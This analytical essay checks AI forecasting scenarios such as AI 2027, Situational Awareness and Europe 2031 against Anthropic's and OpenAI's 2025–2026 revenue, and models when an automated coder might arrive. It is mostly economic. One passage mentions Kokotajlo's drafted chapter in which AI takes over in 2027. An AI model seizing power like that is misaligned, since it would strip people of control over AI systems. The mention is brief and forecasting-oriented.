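Aschenbrenner gives the fullest account of how revenue leads to chips. He expects the compute behind the largest training runs to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, close to Dean's 3.4 for the leading company. He expects a training cluster of about 1 million H100-equivalents to cost tens of billions of dollars around 2026, one of about 10 million to cost hundreds of billions around 2028, and one of about 100 million to cost more than $1 trillion around 2030 and use about 100 gigawatts. The 2030 cluster would have as many H100-equivalents as Dean expects in the whole world at the end of 2027.

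A $100 billion run rate is too small to buy a trillion-dollar cluster directly, or even to rent one for a year, which would cost $200 billion at *AI 2027*'s ratio of $1 of yearly rent for every $5 of hardware. Aschenbrenner argues that once AI was earning $100 billion a year, it would be the biggest source of growth at some of America's largest companies. Their share prices would rise, and each would be willing to invest hundreds of billions, partly by selling bonds. In this argument, revenue serves mainly as evidence that more investment is worthwhile, as it did for Anthropic's investors.

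Unlike OpenBrain, the buyers in his scenario already earn $100 billion to $300 billion a year from other products, so a disappointing year for AI sales wouldn't stop them from building. It might make them lose interest, but that would end the loop more slowly and less certainly. He thinks the growth has to end by the early 2030s anyway, because spending can't keep multiplying once it takes up a large part of the economy.

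In *What 2026 looks like*, companies stop reinvesting revenue in larger training runs in 2024, although sales are good. The largest run of 2023 takes a year and uses a significant fraction of Nvidia's chip output, and companies find it hard to go bigger. In 2024 they spend their money improving and adapting existing models, while new factories relieve the chip shortage. By 2025, training that would have cost $1 billion in 2020 costs $10 million. Better hardware accounts for a factor of ten, and better data and training methods account for another factor of ten. Demand for assistants then causes a new chip shortage in 2026, and large amounts of capital go into factories that take years to build.

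Kokotajlo later added that he had drafted a chapter for 2027 in which AI takes over. When he wrote the story, his median date for advanced AI was around 2029. He had therefore reached an ending much like that of *AI 2027* through a pause in scaling, falling costs and several companies of similar strength, with a revenue boom only in the last year before the takeover. This is fairly good evidence that he didn't need OpenBrain's income to reach such an early date, although the drafted chapter might have given revenue a larger role.

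*Europe 2031* forecasts that the world's AI data centers will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. That is 15% below the 435 gigawatts that the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast reached a year sooner, in 2030. The supply of compute grows more slowly each year, from about 2.2 times annually today to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips.

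*Europe 2031* checks the total against the capacity of those machines. It assumes about 700 of them by 2031, which could in theory produce chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 onward. Adding 340 gigawatts would use about two fifths of that capacity, not counting replacements for old chips. Other industries also need the machines, and memory and packaging could run short first.

Slower growth in supply would make it much harder for a leader to buy its way ahead, because more of each extra dollar of revenue would go to outbidding others for existing compute. If the world's compute grew by a factor of 1.25 a year instead of Dean's 2.25, the same 1.5-fold annual gain in share would mean his leading company's compute grew by a factor of only 1.9 a year instead of 3.4. The share also can't keep growing at that rate, since a company that starts with 20% of the world's compute would need all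 of it four years later.

The team makes the same point about regions. It thinks chipmakers are already working close to full capacity, so building more data centers in Europe would move chips from elsewhere without increasing the total. Europe has about 5% of the world's compute now, reaches 8% in 2028, then falls back to a little over 5%. In the epilogue it has 15% in 2031, with most of the gain coming from the US.

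That would mean about 56 gigawatts in Europe instead of 21. Dean's figures for 2027 are 1.8 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt and $15,000 to $20,000 per H100-equivalent, so the chips for the other 35 gigawatts would cost roughly $1 trillion. The compute forecast doesn't include a revenue stream to pay for them. Its case for the expansion is that Europe would gain bargaining power, because foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that controls a good part of the world's compute. However, American companies would own some of the data centers, so European labs couldn't use all of Europe's share.

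In the forecast, China's share rises from about 11% to 15% by 2031, measured in gigawatts. Chinese chips use more power for the same work, and China's current share in H100-equivalents is only about 5%. The 15% is therefore not directly comparable with the 12% in Dean's table.

### When AI does the research

Like the AI Futures Project, Aschenbrenner thinks that progress speeds up sharply once AI systems can do AI research. In his summary, hundreds of millions of these systems compress ten years of algorithmic progress into one. That is an average research progress multiplier of 10, the level Dean gives OpenBrain for the second quarter of 2027. Aschenbrenner also doubts that a private company will be left to run the process. He expects some kind of US government project by 2027 or 2028, and he worries about America's lead over China.

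L Rudolf L agrees that AI will take over the research but expects it to have much less effect. The blog Astral Codex Ten called his scenario an "extremely slow takeoff", in a passage quoted on the wiki page *L Rudolf L*. But AI progress itself doesn't slow down in the scenario, as L Rudolf L told a reader who complained that it seems to do so mysteriously around 2030. After about 2028, AI systems do AI research at unprecedented speed, though they sometimes have to run expensive experiments. By then almost nothing is held back by a lack of intelligence, and people hardly notice that the models are still getting better.

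This would weaken the link from better models back to revenue. If customers can't tell the newest model from the last one, a lab can't charge much more for it, and a rival a few months behind can sell something just as useful. Expensive experiments would still favor labs with a lot of compute, but a lab would have to fund them by selling a product that several others could match.

The labs in *A History of the Future* compete, and none pulls ahead the way OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, though Anthropic shares safety findings with OpenAI and Google. Anthropic also asks the US State Department to pass the findings on to Chinese labs, but the department refuses. When a reader suggested that the labs would end up replacing the US government, L Rudolf L answered that politicians are good at recognizing threats to their power, and that there is only one government but "several competing labs". He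 doesn't follow individual companies into the middle and late 2030s, so the scenario doesn't show whether a leader emerges by then.

Readers of L Rudolf L's scenario disagreed mainly about how much very intelligent AI could do in the physical world. One expected that within a year or two a robot economy would be growing as fast as grass, and thought the scenario implied doubling times of around a year for decades. If growth were that fast, a lead of a few months would matter far more, because the leader could use it to build factories as well as better software. L Rudolf L's case for a world with many strong labs depends partly on this not happening.

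In *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments deliberately break the loop. The United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. AI Futures Project's plan slows algorithmic progress while letting compute keep growing, and it requires research ideas to be public.

A lab could then still sell AI and spend the income on chips, but it would gain much less from doing so. The plan holds back progress in algorithms, which AI help speeds up directly. Public research also removes most of the head start a lab could get from a secret method, so any lead would have to come from compute or from how well the lab applies what everyone knows. Investors might then see less reason to pay for chips. But stable models and plentiful compute could make for a dull and profitable business, similar to the one in the group's later proposal to move compute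 from research to customers.

Critics in the discussion of *Plan A* would break the loop at a different point. One member of the Lightcone team, which worked on the project for months, favored limiting compute and letting algorithms improve, and guessed that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Under that limit, companies couldn't use their revenue to buy many more chips. Another reader warned that if the world builds a huge stock of chips while holding back algorithms, as in *Plan A*, a single discovery of a much more efficient method would have a far larger effect than it would with fewer chips. The plan includes significant efforts to slow such discoveries, but the success of those efforts matters more as the stock grows.

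### Assumptions with a common origin

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, was the lead author of *AI 2027*, and runs the organization behind *Plan A*, so these scenarios aren't independent evidence. If all three feature rapid progress soon after AI can do research, they reflect one view, revised over five years. *Plan A*'s date of 2030 for superintelligence without government action is the group's newer estimate, so it doesn't confirm the older one.

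*AI 2027* also draws some of its authority from the 2021 essay. The summary of *AI 2027*, which Manuel copied into a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed it. Astral Codex Ten introduced *AI 2027* through the earlier essay, saying that Kokotajlo had got everything right and then listing exceptions. Kokotajlo evaluates the essay himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. A good record is a reason to take his judgment seriously, but the essay gives no yearly revenue for any AI company, so its successes are not direct evidence for OpenBrain's $140 billion.

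*What 2026 looks like* in turn borrowed from an earlier forecast by Cotra. Kokotajlo writes that he basically used her forecast for falling compute costs and gradual improvements in algorithms, but made progress about 50% faster and companies a bit less willing to spend. The hundredfold fall in training costs by 2025 therefore comes largely from her forecast.

*Europe 2031* borrows the most, as its compute page acknowledges. It starts from the AI Futures Project's forecast of world compute, and takes the slowdown and China's future share from that group's forthcoming work. If the group is wrong about chip production, the European scenario will be wrong in the same direction. The check against lithography machines is more independent because it uses an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel. The figure for Europe is also more independent, because the team built it from a database of existing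 and announced data centers. However, announced projects may never open, and the database may omit some real ones.

The team also writes that the borrowed forecast doesn't assume the AI Futures Project's other predictions are right. That is mostly true for chip production but less true for demand, so a reader who doubts Dean's revenue forecast has some reason to lower the European compute figures too.

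Aschenbrenner and Dean both extrapolated from OpenAI's early revenue, and both expected about $1 trillion of AI investment in 2027. People who extrapolate from the same company's early sales will tend to reach similar numbers without borrowing from each other, whether or not the trend continues. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence beyond the sales themselves.

OpenBrain's growing lead is the part of *AI 2027* that gets the least support from other scenarios. No company pulls away from the rest in L Rudolf L's scenario, in Citrini's, or in *What 2026 looks like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. L Rudolf L used the same year-by-year form as Kokotajlo but came to a different view of what automated research would do. Citrini has AI agents carrying out research and development tasks that last many weeks, close to what the AI Futures Project expects, but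 focuses on the money's effects on customers and banks, while *AI 2027* focuses on the money going to a single lab.

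## Checking the revenue forecasts against results in 2025 and 2026

Other scenarios offer little support for OpenBrain's growing lead, but its forecast revenue can now be checked against company results. By early December 2026, Anthropic had published its accounts up to September, and the press had obtained OpenAI's main financial figures through its investors.

### Making the comparison fair

Dean forecast that the leading company would have $14 billion of revenue in calendar year 2025. Anthropic booked $4.6 billion that year, about a third of the forecast. Its run rate at the end of the year was about $9 billion, nearly two thirds of the forecast, but a run rate isn't comparable with Dean's calendar-year figure.

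Dean forecast the revenue of whichever AI lab had the highest revenue. That was OpenAI in 2025, with about $13 billion, and is Anthropic in 2026, so it is fair to check his forecast against a different company each year. FutureSearch's forecast of May 2025 was for OpenAI alone, so it can't fairly be checked against Anthropic's revenue.

The two companies also record sales through cloud providers differently. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service.

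This makes a large difference to Anthropic, because cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 ($7.8 billion of $16.3 billion), up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times. Fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from very little a year earlier, and subtracting them leaves $13.6 billion, 17% less than Anthropic reported. The adjustment may be smaller, since some of the fees may have gone to partners other than cloud companies, and OpenAI doesn't deduct the partner's cut from every sale.

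Dean started from OpenAI's revenue, so OpenAI's method suits his forecast better. The Anthropic figures below are those the company reports, unless marked "net", which means after the 17% deduction.

### What the two companies earned

| Booked revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04B | $1B |
| 2024 | $0.39B | $3.7B |
| 2025 | $4.59B | About $13B |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73B | $5.7B |
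| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56B | $6.7B |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96B | $10B |

(Anthropic's first quarter is a subtraction.)

Anthropic's yearly figures are from *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and its second- and third-quarter figures are from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its amended filing replaced the $16.8 billion that the press first reported for the third quarter. OpenAI's figures for the first two quarters are from FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation* (2026). Its third-quarter figure is from an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

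Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter. Even after adjusting for the accounting difference, Anthropic earned more, with net revenue of about $9.6 billion compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion.

Raising a quarter's growth factor to the fourth power gives an annual factor that can be compared with a yearly forecast. Anthropic's revenue grew by a factor of 1.467 in the third quarter, which is equivalent to a factor of about 4.6 over a year (1.467⁴). For a monthly growth factor, the exponent is twelve.

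| | Growth over the period | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's forecast for 2026 | 1.34x a quarter | 3.2x |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 11.9x | 11.9x |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 2.44x | 36x |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 1.47x | 4.6x |
| Anthropic, October 2026 (run rate) | 1.14x | 4.9x |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 3.5x | 3.5x |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | 1.18x | 1.9x |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | 1.49x | 5.0x |
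| OpenAI, October and November 2026 (run rate) | 1.0x | 1.0x |

Anthropic has grown faster than the forecast in every period. OpenAI has grown faster than the forecast in some periods and slower in others. Its revenue run rate stayed near $25 billion from February through the spring, doubled by the end of September, and then stopped rising.

Annualizing one quarter's growth magnifies small differences. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had been $1 billion lower, its annualized growth would have been 3.6-fold instead of 4.6-fold. The second quarter's 36-fold rate was not a sensible prediction, since it would have taken Anthropic past $400 billion in quarterly revenue within a year.

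The October figure helps test thezvi's view that third-quarter growth was weaker partly because Anthropic's models were in a weak period compared with OpenAI's, and that growth would pick up again after Claude Opus 5.5. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, the run rate rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to about $81 billion at the end of October. That is a 14% increase, almost the same as the third quarter's monthly average of 13.6%. Growth had neither picked up much nor slowed further by then, though Anthropic has warned investors that it probably will slow.

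### OpenAI at $50 billion or $70 billion

In late September 2026, several news outlets put OpenAI's revenue run rate at about $70 billion. In October the figure was $50 billion, and there are two explanations for the difference.

Mills reports that the higher figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the companies. This would require partners' cut of OpenAI's sales to reach $20 billion a year. If partners kept 35% of each sale, as Anthropic's fees suggest, OpenAI would have to sell $57 billion a year through them. OpenAI's share of that would be $37 billion, about three quarters of its $50 billion total, which is hard to reconcile with its large ChatGPT subscription business. If partners kept 80%, sales of $25 billion would be enough.

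Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* describes a miscalculation by investors. They had an estimate of $40 billion for August, heard that revenue had grown by 70%, and increased the estimate by that percentage to get about $70 billion.

The miscalculation account fits the other figures well. FutureSearch's *What will OpenAI's annualized run-rate revenue (ARR) be* (2026) puts growth over the whole third quarter at 70%. Dividing $50 billion by 1.7 gives a run rate of $29 billion at the end of June, a little above the $27 billion that second-quarter revenue implies. On this account, the investors applied a full quarter's growth to an August figure that already included much of that growth. Both accounts could be partly true, and under either one, OpenAI's own method gives $50 billion.

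A newer report supports the lower figure. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November that the company ended the third quarter with a run rate close to $50 billion. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. People familiar with the matter largely blamed the lackluster debut of GPT-6.2. Sales had surged after GPT-6 came out in September, so a single release seems able to speed up or stall a lab's growth within weeks.

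OpenAI calculates this run rate by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so it isn't exactly one month's sales times twelve. A fair comparison would also use Anthropic's net figure for the end of September, about $59 billion instead of $71 billion, which reduces Anthropic's lead from roughly two fifths to roughly a fifth.

### Scoring the dated forecasts

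| Forecast | Result for the best-selling lab | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dean: $14B booked in 2025 | OpenAI, about $13B | 8% too high |
| *AI 2027*, main text: $35B booked in 2026 | Anthropic, on course for $53–56B ($44–47B net) | Too low |
| Dean: $45B booked in 2026 | The same | About right net, otherwise too low |
| Dean: $50B run rate at the end of 2026 | Anthropic, about $81B in October ($67B net) | Five or six months too late |
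| Aschenbrenner: $100B run rate by mid-2026 | Anthropic, about $56B | At least five months too early |
| FutureSearch: $100B run rate by mid-2027 | Open | Likely to come true |

(The results for 2026 and mid-2026 are estimates made here.)

The 2025 forecast was the easiest to make, because Dean published it in April of that year. Its accuracy also depends on OpenAI's reported revenue of $13 billion, which Altman disputed in the podcast interview that Ma described, saying the company was making "well more revenue than that". *AI 2027* forecast in a margin note that AI companies' revenues would triple over 2025, but the combined revenue of the two largest independent labs rose 4.3-fold.

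Anthropic's revenue through September 2026 was $33.2 billion. Its gross revenue for the year will be about $53 billion if monthly sales stay at October's level, or about $56 billion if they keep growing by 14% a month. Both totals are above the $45 billion in Dean's scenario, but the corresponding net figures are $44 billion and $47 billion. The scenario's figure is therefore too low compared with gross revenue but almost exactly right compared with net revenue.

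OpenAI's revenue alone falls short of Dean's line. The company booked $22.4 billion in the first nine months and would add about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter at its current run rate, for a total of roughly $35 billion. That total matches the figure in the main text of *AI 2027*, but only by coincidence. Without Anthropic's revenue, the score would be worse, even though Dean extrapolated from OpenAI's sales and Anthropic had less than a tenth of OpenAI's revenue over 2023 and 2024 combined.

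Both companies reached a $50 billion run rate earlier than forecast. Anthropic's run rate averaged $46 billion in the second quarter, and interpolating smoothly between that quarter and the next gives about $56 billion by the end of June. OpenAI reached $50 billion three months later. Two companies therefore had that level of sales by the autumn, while the scenario has one leading company reaching it.

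Aschenbrenner's date was wrong, but his growth rate, a doubling every six months, was surprisingly accurate. His starting point of $10 billion in early 2025 was too high, since FutureSearch's breakdown put OpenAI at only $6.6 billion. Doubling $6.6 billion every six months gives $53 billion in mid-2026, close to the estimate for Anthropic. He had assumed the sales would go to a company such as Google or Microsoft, but they went to an independent lab.

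### FutureSearch's forecast and the $100 billion mark

In May 2025, FutureSearch's median for OpenAI's run rate in mid-2027 was $39 billion. OpenAI passed that about a year early. FutureSearch has since revised the forecast repeatedly:

| Date of forecast, 2026 | OpenAI's run rate in mid-2027 |
|---|---|
| June 10 | $42B |
| August 20 | $64.5B |
| August 29 | $66B |
| October 16 | $92B |
| November 14 | $95B |

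The forecast more than doubled in five months, mostly because OpenAI's sales jumped over the summer. It rose far above OpenAI's internal target of $62 billion for mid-2027. FutureSearch gives an 80% interval of $64 billion to $144.5 billion and a 50% interval of $78 billion to $116.5 billion.

All of these dates are before the news that OpenAI's growth had stalled. OpenAI would have to grow by 26% to 36% in December to reach the $63–68 billion run rate that FutureSearch assumed for the end of 2026. If it ends the year at $50 billion and then grows at the 20% to 25% a quarter that FutureSearch expects, it will reach $72–78 billion in mid-2027. That is inside the 80% interval but at or below the 25th percentile.

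FutureSearch also underestimated OpenAI's advertising revenue. It gave a 9% chance that advertising would reach a run rate of $2.5–3 billion by December 2026, with a median of $1.8 billion. OpenAI says advertising recently reached $3 billion. Total revenue can therefore fall short of a forecast even when a new product does much better than expected.

Anthropic can reach $100 billion much more easily. It was at $81 billion at the end of October and needs to grow by only 2.7% a month to get there by the end of June 2027, or about 5% a month counting net revenue. The original FutureSearch scenario, in which some lab reaches $100 billion by mid-2027, will probably come true, even though FutureSearch gave OpenAI less than a one-in-ten chance of doing it.

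FutureSearch's account of how a lab would reach $100 billion in revenue looks less accurate. It expected two thirds of that to come from agents hired at a monthly price, and little of the growth to come from the API. But a majority of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, as *Anthropic's IPO* explains. Many of those tokens go to coding and office agents, so FutureSearch correctly predicted that customers would want agents, and its main mistake was about how they would pay for them.

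Anthropic's revenue is also spread very unevenly across its customers. Financial Express reports that in the twelve months to September 30, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000, and around 250 spent at least $10 million. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of this year's revenue. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, while total revenue had risen about thirteenfold. If those figures cover the same customers, roughly 70% of recent revenue came from organizations that were already buying Claude the year before. A forecast that multiplies the number of new subscribers by a fixed price would miss most of this growth.

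On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast in *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025) was an 82.5% chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic will have revenue of at least $100 billion in calendar year 2027. Only two people had contributed to the forecast, and one of them changing their mind could move it, so Anthropic's sales are a better guide.

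If Anthropic's run rate grows tenfold in 2026, it will end the year at $90 billion. thezvi quotes someone who had bet against a tenfold rise and now gave himself about a 30% chance of winning. Reaching $90 billion from October's level would take growth of 5.4% a month. After that, growth of less than 2% a month would be enough for Anthropic to book $100 billion in sales in 2027.

Dean's forecast of $140 billion for 2027 is harder to reach. Starting from $90 billion, Anthropic's run rate would have to rise to about $195 billion by the end of the year. On the net measure, it would have to nearly triple, which is close to the growth Dean expected. Altman's hint of $100 billion for OpenAI in 2027 now looks more ambitious than Dean's forecast. If he meant booked revenue, OpenAI's run rate would have to more than triple during the year.

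### The AI Futures Project's own grades

The AI Futures Project has twice graded *AI 2027* by estimating how fast the world is progressing relative to the scenario. In February 2026 it put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue and valuation together scored 80%. Valuation alone scored 44%, which implies that revenue scored about 116% and was ahead of schedule. The research progress multiplier, which measures how much AI speeds up software research, scored only 17%.

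The 17% is the share of the predicted increase in AI's research speed-up that had happened, not the share of the predicted speed-up itself. The group measured the increase from its April 2025 estimate, which it later decided had been too high. Suppose, for example, that forecasters think AI makes research 20% faster and expect that to rise to 50% in a year. A year later they estimate 25%, but they also decide that the true starting figure was 5%. The speed-up has risen by 5 of the predicted 30 points (17%) if measured from the old starting figure, but by 20 points (67%) if measured from the new one.

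The low grade mostly reflects an error about the past. The error still matters because a lab that starts with a lower speed-up gets less help from AI at every later date unless it catches up.

By August, the group thought events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. The research speed-up still lagged far behind the other measures. Some of the improvement since February may have come from the group no longer grading old predictions about benchmarks and compute in 2025. The group thought its largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. It also thought China's government had not brought its AI projects together, which the scenario had placed in mid-2026.

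Valuations have moved closer to the forecast since February. In a post that month, the group forecast that the leading company would be worth $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026. In early December, Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their listing price, which would make the company worth about $2.2 trillion.

### Revenue without much faster research

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, argued after the February grading that the overall score of 65% was misleading. He thought the research speed-up was the most important part of the forecast, because everything that happens in 2027 in the scenario depends on it. The overall score came mostly from areas such as benchmark results and data center construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the world. He acknowledged that revenue was doing much better.

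Kokotajlo replied that revenue is a fairly direct measure of real-world capability, and that it had risen above the forecast since the grading. Lifland pointed out that nobody can observe the research speed-up, so its grade was an educated guess. He also thought that stories of businesses struggling to use AI should count for little next to such a steep rise in sales. Newman corrected his description of the 17% but still defended a version of his argument. He said the labs' revenue was extraordinary for such a young technology, but far too small for AI that could do everything its benchmark scores suggested.

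Lifland is persuasive about adoption, since companies wouldn't multiply their spending ninefold in a year on something they couldn't use. But a model can be worth a great deal to customers while speeding up research only a little. US companies pay software engineers about $229 billion a year, by FutureSearch's count. A tool that made those engineers 20% more productive would be worth up to $46 billion a year in the United States alone. If the tool also made a lab's researchers 20% more productive, and compute for experiments mattered as much as their labor, as Cotra assumes, research would go only about 10% faster.

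The scenario requires far more than that. Dean's average multiplier for the first quarter of 2027 is 4, which under Cotra's assumption would require researchers to work 16 times as fast. Revenue could exceed every forecast in *AI 2027* long before AI sped up researchers that much.

Anthropic's use of Claude shows a similar gap between how much people use AI and how much it speeds them up. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, yet METR estimated in November that the company's overall progress was about twice as fast as before. The doubling is still a much better result for the scenario than the 17% grade suggested, and the estimate relies on internal data that neither Newman nor the AI Futures Project had.

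A reader of Newman's essay also objected that *AI 2027* tells two stories. In the first, current trends continue until early 2027, and in the second, AI suddenly becomes able to do most office work. In the reader's view, predicting the first correctly is only weak evidence for the second. Lifland expects some evidence about the second to appear before AI is that capable, but thinks people will need to interpret it carefully.

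Even if the scenario is right, revenue probably won't be the clearest evidence for it. In Dean's tables, OpenBrain's revenue grows 3.2-fold in 2026 and 3.1-fold in 2027, while its multiplier rises from 4 at the start of 2027 to 2,000 at the end. OpenBrain's yearly sales alone would not show that a takeoff had begun.

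## Using revenue to forecast when coding is automated

In *AI 2027*, revenue follows from capability. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reverses the inference, using the leading lab's revenue as evidence of when an automated coder will arrive. It defines an automated coder as an AI so capable that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

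Their model previously extrapolated METR's time horizons to forecast when an automated coder would arrive. But nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, and forecasters disagree about whether the trend will get steeper, which can change the date a great deal. The group therefore added two methods, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers.

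Someone who expects an automated coder in 2027 because revenue is growing fast can't then cite the automated coder as a reason to expect fast revenue growth.

### From a run rate to a date

The revenue method has three steps. The forecasters fit the leading lab's run rate as an exponential function of its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They guess what the run rate would be when a lab had just built an automated coder. Then they find the ECI score that goes with that run rate, and the date when their model reaches it. The fitted curve is:

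R(E) = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀) / k)

E is an ECI score and R(E) is the leading lab's run rate at that score. E₀ and R₀ are the current score and run rate, and k is the number of ECI points that go with a tenfold rise in the run rate. If scores rise steadily, the wait is:

t = (k / g) × log₁₀(R* / R₀)

R* is the run rate at which an automated coder would exist, and t is the number of years until the run rate reaches it. The score rises by g points a year. AI Futures Project puts k at 15 for the period so far. In August, it put the current score at 161 and g at 15 points a year.

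Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $65 billion at the end of July, according to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth 30 trillion* (2026). To reach an illustrative threshold of $1 trillion, revenue has to grow by a factor of 15.4, which has a base-10 logarithm of 1.19. That growth requires 17.8 more ECI points, for a score of about 179. At 15 points a year, this would take 1.2 years, until October 2027.

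With k and g both at 15, revenue grows tenfold a year. If revenue grows only sixfold a year while ECI scores rise at the same rate, each tenfold rise in revenue corresponds to 19.3 ECI points instead of 15. The required score would then be 184, and it would be reached in 1.5 years, in February 2028.

If growth is steady, extrapolating revenue directly over time would give the same dates as forecasting through ECI. The dates differ when AI progress changes speed. If help from AI doubled g to 30 points a year, the wait in the first example would fall to about seven months. If a shortage of data centers cut g to 10, the wait would rise to 1.8 years.

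### What revenue goes with an automated coder

Each of the three forecasters guessed his own threshold. Kokotajlo's can be roughly inferred from his published dates. He wrote that all three methods gave him about the same answer, and his model's median was about December 2027. For the revenue method to give that date at the growth rates the group uses, the threshold would have to be roughly $600 billion to $940 billion, or somewhat higher if the model has AI speeding up its own progress before then.

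The next table shows how the date changes with the threshold, starting from $65 billion at the end of July 2026.

| Threshold | Tenfold growth a year | Sixfold | Threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300B | March 2027 | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| $1T | October 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |
| $3T | March 2028 | September 2028 | January 2030 |

If revenue grows sixfold a year, doubling the revenue threshold delays the forecast date by less than five months, so a twofold error, which is easy to make, matters fairly little. But thresholds of $300 billion and $3 trillion both seem defensible, and they give dates 15 months apart.

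One way to choose a revenue threshold is to start from programmers' wages. FutureSearch puts the US wage bill for software engineering at $229 billion. If a lab's automated coder did all that work at half the price, it would bring in about $115 billion. Sales abroad and in other occupations would add to this, perhaps several times over. But customers take time to reorganize, so when a lab first had an automated coder, it would be earning much less than the coder would eventually bring in.

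In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has an automated coder in January 2027, when its run rate is about $50 billion. Anthropic passed that run rate in the summer of 2026, and people still direct its research, so the scenario's revenue threshold was too low. Kokotajlo's inferred threshold is now more than ten times higher. It rose that much in 16 months, so it could change again.

### Why the forecast uses slower growth

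Anthropic's run rate has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but AI Futures Project expects this growth to slow soon and uses a median current rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year. The group also acknowledges that its fit leaves out other influences on revenue, such as the share of compute that labs give to customers and the profit margin on it. Even if those stayed constant, revenue might not be an exponential function of ECI. The group adjusts its parameters intuitively to account for these limitations.

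Some evidence supports their choice of slower growth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. OpenAI's revenue run rate had doubled in the six months to February 2024, equivalent to fourfold growth a year. If revenue were a fixed exponential function of ECI, that growth would have risen to about fourteenfold a year (4^1.9). But OpenAI's revenue grew less than fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Rivals took some of the missing growth, but OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew only 4.3-fold in 2025.

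Anthropic's recent results depart from the fit in the same direction. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on METR's assessment, says that Anthropic's score on its own version of the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward. If a point on that version equals an ECI point, the fit predicts that revenue should have grown 86-fold a year. The run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $81 billion ten months later, equivalent to 14-fold a year. At that rate, each tenfold rise in revenue corresponds to about 25 points on the index.

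In both cases, scores began rising faster, but revenue didn't keep pace. This is a problem for the method, which is supposed to improve on a simple revenue trend by responding when AI progress changes speed.

People who forecast revenue for other purposes expect much slower growth than five to seven times a year. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO valuation hinges on revenue forecasts two years ahead*, reports that Anthropic was projecting revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. Reaching that from $65 billion in July 2026 would require growth of about 1.8 times a year. At that pace, the run rate would take nearly five years to reach $1 trillion. Aswath Damodaran, a valuation expert at New York University, thinks Anthropic could plausibly approach $1 trillion in a decade, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Values Anthropic At Under $1.5 Trillion, Slams Share Structure*.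 His worst case for 2036 is $200 billion. Anthropic's chief executive, however, has suggested that the company will need $1 trillion a year within a few years to stay ahead of its spending, according to The Business Times' *The trillion-dollar question hanging over AI*. Because he was describing what the company needs, this is weak evidence about its future revenue.

Kokotajlo could fairly reply that Damodaran isn't assuming an automated coder, and that a company selling shares has reasons to project cautiously. But these points mean that the growth rate in the revenue method already depends partly on how fast the forecaster expects AI to improve.

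Sixfold growth also can't last long. If it continued until January 2030, Lifland's median date for the automated coder, the leading lab's run rate would be about $30 trillion, well over a tenth of the world economy. A forecaster who expects a long wait for the automated coder therefore has to assume that revenue growth will slow.

### The coding speed-up method

AI Futures Project gives coding uplift the most weight of the three methods. The simplest version needs only three numbers, and Kokotajlo's medians for them were:

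- Uplift today is 2, so engineers work twice as fast with AI as without it.
- The extra speed, which is uplift minus 1, doubles every 5 months.
- An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

The extra speed has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. This gives a forecast of May 2028. The full model allows for changes in the speed of AI progress, including those caused by AI help.

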